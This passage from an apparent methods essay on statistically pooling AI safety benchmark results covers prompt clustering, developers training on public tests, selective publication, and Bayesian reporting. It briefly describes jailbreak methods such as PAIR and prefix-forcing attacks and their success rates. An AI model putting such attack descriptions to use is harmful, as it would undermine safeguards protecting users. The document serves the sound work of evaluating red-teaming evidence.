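The benchmark's overall rate is the plain average of the cluster probabilities, so twenty versions of one attack count as one. To fit the model, the software draws many values of S from the prior and weights each by how well its clusters explain the results.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested it on two small language models and four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses, running each prompt 25 times. The new model reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4–73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters. The usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

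The correction can change how two models compare. On one set of attacks, the ordinary success rates were 31% for one model and 21% for the other. With clustering, they were 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled clusters, they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order, so the result depends on how the prompts are grouped.

An evaluator should be careful about using the model's intervals as standard errors in a pooled analysis. For the first of those two models, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the effective number of prompts had fallen. With 25 runs per prompt, the success probability of each existing cluster is known quite precisely, and the interval does not account for other clusters the benchmark might have included. For a wider population of prompts, an evaluator can simply multiply σ by the square root of the overstatement factor, which is between 1.1 and 2.4 here. This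 is cautious because it treats all prompts in a cluster as a single prompt.

### Training against the public tests

Successive versions of a model family can share a subtler error if their developer trains them on public safety tests or on material derived from those tests. Such training can be legitimate. Chao and colleagues, for example, published their collection of successful jailbreaks partly so that developers could use it to train models to resist jailbreaking.

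Such training can improve a score more than it improves safety in general. Beyer and colleagues report that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when the test prompts come from its training dataset or a similar one. Their example is R2D2, which was trained against an attack that tries to make the model begin its response with a particular phrase. R2D2 also resisted other attacks with the same aim, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

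A contrast between an old and a new version doesn't cancel this error, because only the new version has had the extra training. All the public benchmarks would show a similar improvement, τ would look small, and the pooled contrast would overstate the improvement on unseen tests. In the earlier example of three agreeing red-team studies, a shared error of only 0.09 on the log-odds scale was enough to change the verdict under a half-normal(0.5) prior.

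Outsiders can rarely check for such training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that making more prompts and methods public makes it harder to establish that the tested models were not trained on them. Keeping prompts secret avoids this problem but prevents outsiders from checking whether two benchmarks overlap. MLCommons proposes publishing aggregate results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the details.

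Pooling several versions from the same family does not add independent evidence either. *AI Cartography* notes that many entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models, so counting them separately makes any analysis look more precise than it is.

### Choosing which results to publish

Unlike the links described so far, selection concerns results that the evaluator cannot see. Suppose a developer runs eight large benchmarks from a population with a pooled failure rate of 20% and a τ of 0.7, and publishes only the three lowest rates. On average, the published log-odds lie 0.92 standard deviations below μ, so the pooled rate is about 12%. The three results also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of 0.7, because they all come from the same end of the distribution.

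Red-teamers have the opposite incentive, because a successful attack is more interesting than a failed one. If they published only results above the average of the same population, the pooled rate would be about 30% and the standard deviation again about 0.4. Both kinds of selection make τ look smaller, but selection by developers makes a model look safer, while selection by red-teamers makes it look more dangerous. A wider prior on τ would lengthen the interval without moving its centre back to 20%. Pooling three results of each kind would give about 19%, but only because the two selections are about equally strong in this example.

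There is good evidence that developers can choose which tests to run and report. The benchmark table in the *AI Index Report 2026* is mostly empty, and AI News points out that only GPT-5.2 has a result for the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current practice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also accepts that developers have an incentive to present their systems favourably.

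A developer may leave out a result for reasons other than hiding a bad one. The developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave social-impact reporting low priority unless it helped with sales or legal compliance, which would leave results missing whether they were good or bad. None of these sources measures how far selection shifts a pooled safety score. The closest evidence is Stanford HAI's observation that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report, but differences in method could also explain that.

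In red-teaming, selection often happens within a study. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers on attacks report the settings that maximise the success rate for the resources available. Attacks that make many attempts also give the judge many chances to produce a false positive. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. Some red-teaming is meant only to show that a harmful behaviour is possible, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". A collection of such proofs is little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

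### Why tests for publication bias fail here

Medical researchers look for missing studies by comparing small studies with large ones. If small studies are published only when their results are striking, those published will show larger effects than the large studies do. Egger's test, the best-known version, uses a regression to check whether results change with their standard errors.

Fitting a regression line to three benchmarks leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it, so the slope must be at least 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. With five benchmarks, it must be at least 3.2 times its standard error. Heterogeneity between benchmarks makes the slope even harder to detect.

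Suppose that five benchmarks have 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 prompts, that their true rates are near 20% with a τ of 0.5, and that selection raises each result by one standard error. The smallest benchmark would then report about 26%, and the largest about 21%. If τ is known, the test detects this bias about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Doubling the bias raises the detection rate only to about 8%. With three benchmarks of 50, 200 and 800 prompts, the test detects the original bias about 5% of the time, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence against bias.

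More benchmarks would not always solve the problem. The test assumes that selection acts mainly on the noisy results of small studies. A developer who picks favourable results from a set of large benchmarks is selecting on their true differences, so the bias is unrelated to the standard errors. The test cannot be run if all the benchmarks are the same size. It can also give a false positive, for instance if experts wrote the prompts for the small benchmarks by hand and made them harder to resist.

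The evaluator lacks a list of the tests that were run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of evaluation evidence that would signal a substantial increase in risk. If such a register named eight benchmarks and the safety report gave results for three, a reader would at least know that five were missing.

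## What can be reported instead of, or beside, a pooled average?

An evaluator who doubts that the benchmarks are exchangeable, independent or unselected can report something other than a pooled mean. The alternatives estimate different things, and some still depend on τ.

| Approach | What it estimates | Does it need τ? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results | the true result on each benchmark | no |
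| Fixed mix | a weighted average over the chosen benchmarks | no |
| Pooling within groups | a mean for each kind of benchmark | yes, from fewer benchmarks |
| Robust mixture | a common mean that some benchmarks may not share | yes, and a mixture weight |
| Item-level hierarchical model | results at every level, from prompts to domains | yes, at each level |
| Panel of models | how a model compares with others on the same benchmarks | yes, partly learned from other models |

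### Separate results

The simplest report is a table with one row per benchmark, giving the rate, its interval, the number of items and the scorer. For the invented benchmarks, the rates would be 10% for A (7–13%), 20% for B (14–27%) and 30% for C (19–44%). If the policy limit is 25%, A is clearly below it, and B and C could be above or below it.

The table requires no assumptions about a wider population, but its estimates for small benchmarks are less precise than they could be if they also used data from the others. It also leaves the decision to readers, who may average the rows by eye or look only at the worst one. Suppose a policy fails a model if any observed rate exceeds 25%. A model with a true rate of 20% on every benchmark would fail about 6% of the time if tested on one benchmark of 150 prompts, but 28% of the time if tested on five of that size. This rule would also give developers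 a reason to publish fewer results.

A decision based on several benchmarks therefore needs a rule for combining them. Every report should still include the table, because it lets readers apply a different rule.

### A fixed mix with declared weights

A fixed mix is a weighted average of the benchmarks at hand and does not estimate rates on other benchmarks. With equal weights, the average rate for A, B and C is 20%, with an interval of 15–25%.

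Raw rates work better for this purpose than log-odds because their average is easier to interpret. If 60% of the relevant requests in a deployment resemble A's prompts and 20% resemble each of the others, the weighted average of 16% estimates how often the model would fail on those requests. Weights can also reflect how serious each harm is, but the average is then an index rather than a failure rate.

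The main objection is that the weights can put the average anywhere between the lowest and highest result. A developer who chose them after seeing the results could report 16%, while a critic who gave 60% of the weight to C would report 24%. Declaring the weights beforehand prevents this. The evaluator can also report how much the weights would have to change to alter the verdict. Here, if A and B shared the remaining weight equally, the average would exceed 25% only if C had more than two-thirds of the weight.

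### Pooling within groups

Another option is to pool only benchmarks that measure the same behaviour with comparable scorers and attempt limits. This removes the predictable differences that break exchangeability, but leaves very few benchmarks in each group.

In the earlier example of two benchmarks with strict scorers and two with lenient ones, each pair has a standard deviation of about 0.28 on the log-odds scale. With only two results, the upper end of the 95% interval for τ is 32 times the observed standard deviation. If the evaluator assumes that both groups have the same τ, the two pairs provide two degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.14 to 1.7. Even then, the prior strongly affects the width of each group's interval.

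The evaluator could also choose the groups after seeing the results. To avoid this, the evaluator should define them in advance from the benchmarks' documentation or patterns in other models' results, such as the three factors in the 192-model study.

It may seem more efficient to keep all the benchmarks in one model and adjust for their features. Meta-regression does this by replacing the lower line of the random-effects model with

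θ_i ~ N(μ + βx_i, τ²)

where x_i describes a feature of benchmark i, such as 1 for a lenient scorer and 0 for a strict one, and β is the feature's effect. With three benchmarks, two features can fit any set of results perfectly and leave no information about τ. With five benchmarks, four features can do the same.

Adjusting for even one feature causes problems. If only one benchmark has a lenient scorer, and there is no prior information about β, then β accounts for any difference between that benchmark and the others, so the estimate of μ for strict scorers is the same as if the evaluator had dropped the benchmark. With four benchmarks, a feature shared by two of them has a one in three chance of separating the two highest results from the two lowest, even if it has no effect. An evaluator who tries several features will probably find one that seems to explain the results.

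Removing a difference between benchmarks may be easier than modeling it. If the evaluator has kept the model's answers, one scorer can grade all of them, much as Khan and Hadfield-Menell had every scorer judge the same answers. This requires only additional scoring, but it replaces a known difference between benchmarks with an error they all share.

### Letting a benchmark leave the pool

Robust mixture models allow that some benchmarks may not belong with the rest. The best-known version comes from basket trials, which test one drug on several small groups of patients, called baskets. Each basket has a different disease, but all the patients share the same genetic mutation. The drug may work in only some baskets.

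The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives each basket two possible distributions. Applied to benchmarks, it is

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability π_i

θ_i ~ N(m_i, v_i) with probability 1 − π_i

In the upper line, benchmark i belongs to the common distribution. In the lower line, it has its own prior, whose mean m_i and variance v_i the analyst chooses, and the other benchmarks' results don't affect its estimate.

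Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients. They set each method's threshold so that, if the drug worked in no basket, each basket had a 10% chance of a false positive. When the drug worked in one basket, the false positive rate in the others rose to 16.9% with a single common distribution and to 11.8% with EXNEX. When it worked in two to four baskets, the common distribution gave rates between 22% and 42%. EXNEX reached 16.1% when the drug worked in four. A safety evaluator would make the equivalent error if good results on other benchmarks led them to clear a model on one where it behaves badly.

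Separate analyses avoid this error but detect a real effect less often. When the drug worked in all five baskets, they detected the effect 88.0% of the time, compared with 92.2% for EXNEX.

The weight π_i is the prior probability that benchmark i belongs to the common distribution. Analysts usually set it to 0.5 for every basket because they seldom have better information. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) advises adapting the weights to the application. The model also assumes that benchmarks leave the common distribution independently of one another, although an evaluator would expect two over-refusal benchmarks to leave together. If the evaluator already knows that a benchmark measures something else, its weight should be close to zero, and leaving the benchmark out of the pool is simpler.

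*A basket trial design based on power priors* (2023) points out that the results update the weights. The three results for Claude Opus 4.6, which were high on BBQ and TruthfulQA and much lower on sycophancy, show how much the weights change. This example assumes that τ is 0.5, and that μ and each separate benchmark have a normal prior centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale.

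| Prior weight π | Probability that BBQ and TruthfulQA share a distribution without sycophancy | Probability that sycophancy shares one with either |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | below 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 96% | below 0.1% |

The results show that the sycophancy benchmark does not belong with BBQ and TruthfulQA, but the prior weight largely determines whether we conclude that those two share a distribution. The weight also affects predictions for a new benchmark, which may come from outside the common distribution. If BBQ and TruthfulQA share a distribution, the probability that Opus would give fewer than 90% safe answers on a new benchmark is 45% with a weight of 0.5 and 11% with a weight of 0.9. A robust mixture protects individual estimates from an outlier, but its predictions for new benchmarks depend on a guess about how common outliers are.

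Estimating the weight does not remove this problem. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* gives the weight a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, but Daniells and colleagues note that such a prior changes the inference little compared with fixing the weight. They propose calculating each weight from how closely a basket's results resemble the others'. In their strictest version, a basket can borrow only if its observed response rate exactly equals another basket's. This lowered the false positive rate from 16.1% to 11.2% when the drug worked in four baskets, but raised power only 1.4 percentage points above that of separate analyses. Benchmarks with hundreds of prompts would rarely have identical rates, so this version would almost never pool them.

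### HiBayES and item-level models

The methods so far start from one result per benchmark, but a hierarchical model can start from the individual answers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It has levels for repeated attempts at the same item, items within a subdomain (usually one benchmark), subdomains within a domain such as coding, and the AI models tested. Each level has its own standard deviation, and each estimate draws partly on data from others at the same level.

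An item-level model is useful when answers are correlated. In one example, four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents, about ten times each. Most tasks had a success rate of either zero or one, and a beta-binomial model fitted the data better than a binomial one. An item-level model can therefore correct standard errors that are too small.

A simpler example concerns a single AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. With n_j items in domain j, the model is essentially

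successes_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) ~ N(μ, τ²)

where logit(p_j) is the log-odds of success. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). A plain average over all items would be 78%, because reasoning has over five times as many items. The hierarchical model puts the overall estimate midway between the two domains, which Luettgau and colleagues consider the intuitive answer.

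τ describes variation between domains, of which there are only two. The published equations give it a half-normal(0.1) prior, which has a 95% quantile of 0.2, but the log-odds of the two domains have a standard deviation of 1.26. The next table shows what the two published rates imply under three priors, without prior information about μ.

| Prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | 95% interval for the overall success rate |
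|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.1) | 0.36 | 57–78% |
| Half-normal(0.5) | 0.79 | 39–88% |
| Half-normal(1) | 1.12 | 24–93% |

Even with more than 8,000 answers, the estimate of the overall rate depends almost entirely on the prior, and ten times as many answers would hardly change the table. The prior has little effect on the estimates for coding and reasoning, because each domain has enough items to outweigh it.

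Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate data from the prior to see whether the data look plausible. A check would have revealed the problem here, because fewer than one in a million simulations from a half-normal(0.1) prior would produce two domains this far apart. Their second example compares two AI models on four benchmarks and uses the same narrow prior at every level.

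The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary presents reliable evaluation with smaller datasets as a practical benefit. This is plausible when each benchmark has few items, but not when there are few benchmarks. In the same framework, Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs care with pooled results, because a model with an interval of 15–25% would count as equivalent to one with an interval of 7–41%, although the second model could be far safer or far less safe. An equivalence test with a margin, like the one Gringras registered, avoids this mistake.

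### Learning heterogeneity from other models

If other model families have been tested on the same benchmarks, their results show how much the benchmarks differ. Hardy and colleagues give each benchmark a level b, which affects all models alike, and an interaction g with each model. The evaluator can estimate each benchmark's level from the other models' results, subtract it, and compare the new model with those models, even if the benchmarks have different scorers. Predicting a result on a new benchmark still requires the spread of b, and testing a hundred models on four benchmarks provides only four values of b.

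When comparing two models, only the interaction, g, matters. Ten models on four benchmarks provide (10 − 1)(4 − 1) = 27 independent pieces of information about the spread of g. The 95% interval for that spread would run from 0.79 to 1.36 times the observed standard deviation, compared with 0.57 to 3.7 times for one set of four results. This precision assumes that the models are independent and that the interaction has the same spread on every benchmark.

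Gringras's data on six models from different developers give a rough value for τ. The interaction between model and benchmark had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two unrelated models should vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of about 6 × √2, or 8.5 points. Near a safe rate of 75%, this is a τ of 0.45 on the log-odds scale. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.67 has a median of 0.45, so this small panel supports a somewhat wider prior than the usual medical one.

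Whether this value transfers depends on how closely related the compared models are. If σ_g is the standard deviation of g and r is the correlation between the two models' interactions, the contrast has

τ² = 2σ_g²(1 − r)

Unrelated models have an r near zero. Successive versions of one family probably share strengths and weaknesses, and if r were 0.8, τ would fall from 0.45 to 0.20. The best source for an old-versus-new contrast is therefore other families' old-versus-new contrasts on the same benchmarks with the same scorers.

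The updates should also be of a similar kind, since a large change in how readily a model refuses can produce much more varied contrasts than a minor update. Benchmarks on which nearly every model scores 0% or 100% are also a poor source because they leave little room for differences. If the new version was trained on the public tests, earlier contrasts would not reveal this.

An evaluator who doubts that the panel's spread applies to a new evaluation can mix the panel's prior with a wider one. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing posterior results, within a company or openly, to use as priors in later evaluations. They also propose predicting a model's results from those of another model in its family. Both proposals would require developers to run the same benchmarks on successive models, which they rarely do in public.

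### What a standard protocol adds

A shared protocol could supply such a panel. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports results for eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. Each model receives the original requests and versions rewritten with 11 jailbreak techniques, and the same automated scorer judges all the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, an increase of 7.57 percentage points that MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap".

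This design removes several of the differences that make published attack success rates hard to pool, because every model faces the same requests, attacks and scorer, and the gap is calculated within each model. It is still one benchmark, however. The gaps for the 11 hazards range from −2.64 to 15.11 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4, but the hazards cannot be treated as separate benchmarks because they share a prompt source, a set of attacks and a scorer.

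The results also show why heterogeneity in one group of models may not apply to another. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average implies that the average gap for the five larger models was close to zero, and three of those had negative gaps. MLCommons regards this difference between smaller and larger models as preliminary because it tested so few models.

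Using the same scorer throughout does not guarantee accurate rates. On 859 answers that people had labelled, the scorer missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would score about 38%, twice the average rate under attack. The scorer's error rates on the benchmark itself must therefore be different, so nobody can use the rates from the labelled answers to correct the benchmark's results. Errors that are the same with and without an attack would partly cancel in the gap between the two results, but MLCommons warns that errors may vary between attacks, hazards and models.

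Outsiders cannot yet use the benchmark to estimate the interaction between model and hazard, because MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can publish margins of error. The baseline for one model and one hazard uses 24 requests, so at a rate of 11% its standard error would be more than 6 percentage points. MLCommons could instead publish the estimated standard deviation of the interaction, which would help other evaluators choose a prior without revealing any single model's weakness.

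The protocol would also have to stay the same from one version to the next. Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points, but MLCommons says the lower figure in version 1.0 is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and scorer all changed. It calls version 1.0 a "design study", a first run that measures how much variance each part of the process contributes, to show which parts the next release should sample more heavily. To learn about τ, evaluators would need several independently built protocols of this kind, all run on the same models.

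### A reporting procedure

When a pooled estimate is still worthwhile, the report should clearly show how much the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose A, B and C test the same behaviour with the same scorer and attempt limit, and the policy allows at most a 5% probability that the pooled attack success rate exceeds 25%.

The evaluator starts by naming the target and the scale. Here, the target is the mean μ over similar benchmarks, on the log-odds scale.

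Next, the evaluator chooses the prior, before anyone has seen the results. Röver and colleagues suggest considering which differences between studies are plausible on the chosen scale, how large other known effects are, and whether relevant outside data exist. For absolute rates, an evaluator might choose half-normal(1) because it allows for much more variation than the usual prior for contrasts but still makes a 22-fold difference in odds between two benchmarks rare. The plan should also state that the verdict will be based on this prior, so that nobody can switch to a more convenient one later.

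The report then shows the result under the chosen prior, a prior with half its scale, and one with twice its scale. The central estimate is about 18% under all three.

| Prior on τ | 95% interval for μ | Probability that μ exceeds 25% | 95% interval for a new benchmark | Probability that a new benchmark exceeds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal(0.5) | 9–33% | 12% | 5–51% | 25% |
| Half-normal(1) | 7–41% | 18% | 2–68% | 30% |
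| Half-normal(2) | 4–54% | 23% | 1–85% | 34% |

The model fails the policy under all three priors. It would pass only if the half-normal prior had a scale below about 0.24, which implies a 95% probability that τ is below 0.47. Few readers would accept such a prior, because the three observed results have a standard deviation of 0.68. In the example of three agreeing studies, by contrast, the verdict changed at a scale a reasonable analyst might choose.

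The prediction for a new benchmark belongs next to the pooled mean, and a short statement can give both: "We estimate an average attack success rate of 18% on benchmarks of this kind (95% interval 7–41%, half-normal(1) prior fixed in advance). The probability that this average exceeds 25% is 18%, above the permitted 5%. It would be within that limit only with a prior scale below 0.24. On a new benchmark of this kind, we expect a rate between 2% and 68%." The table of separate results would follow, with the scorer and attempt limit for each.

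A regulator or a body such as MLCommons could set a standard heterogeneity prior for each type of safety result, with separate priors for absolute rates, contrasts between unrelated models and contrasts between successive versions. Röver and colleagues argue that drug approval and similar regulatory work need such a standard, to avoid later disputes when different priors lead to conflicting conclusions. The first priors would rest mostly on judgement, but developers could no longer choose the one that suited their own results.
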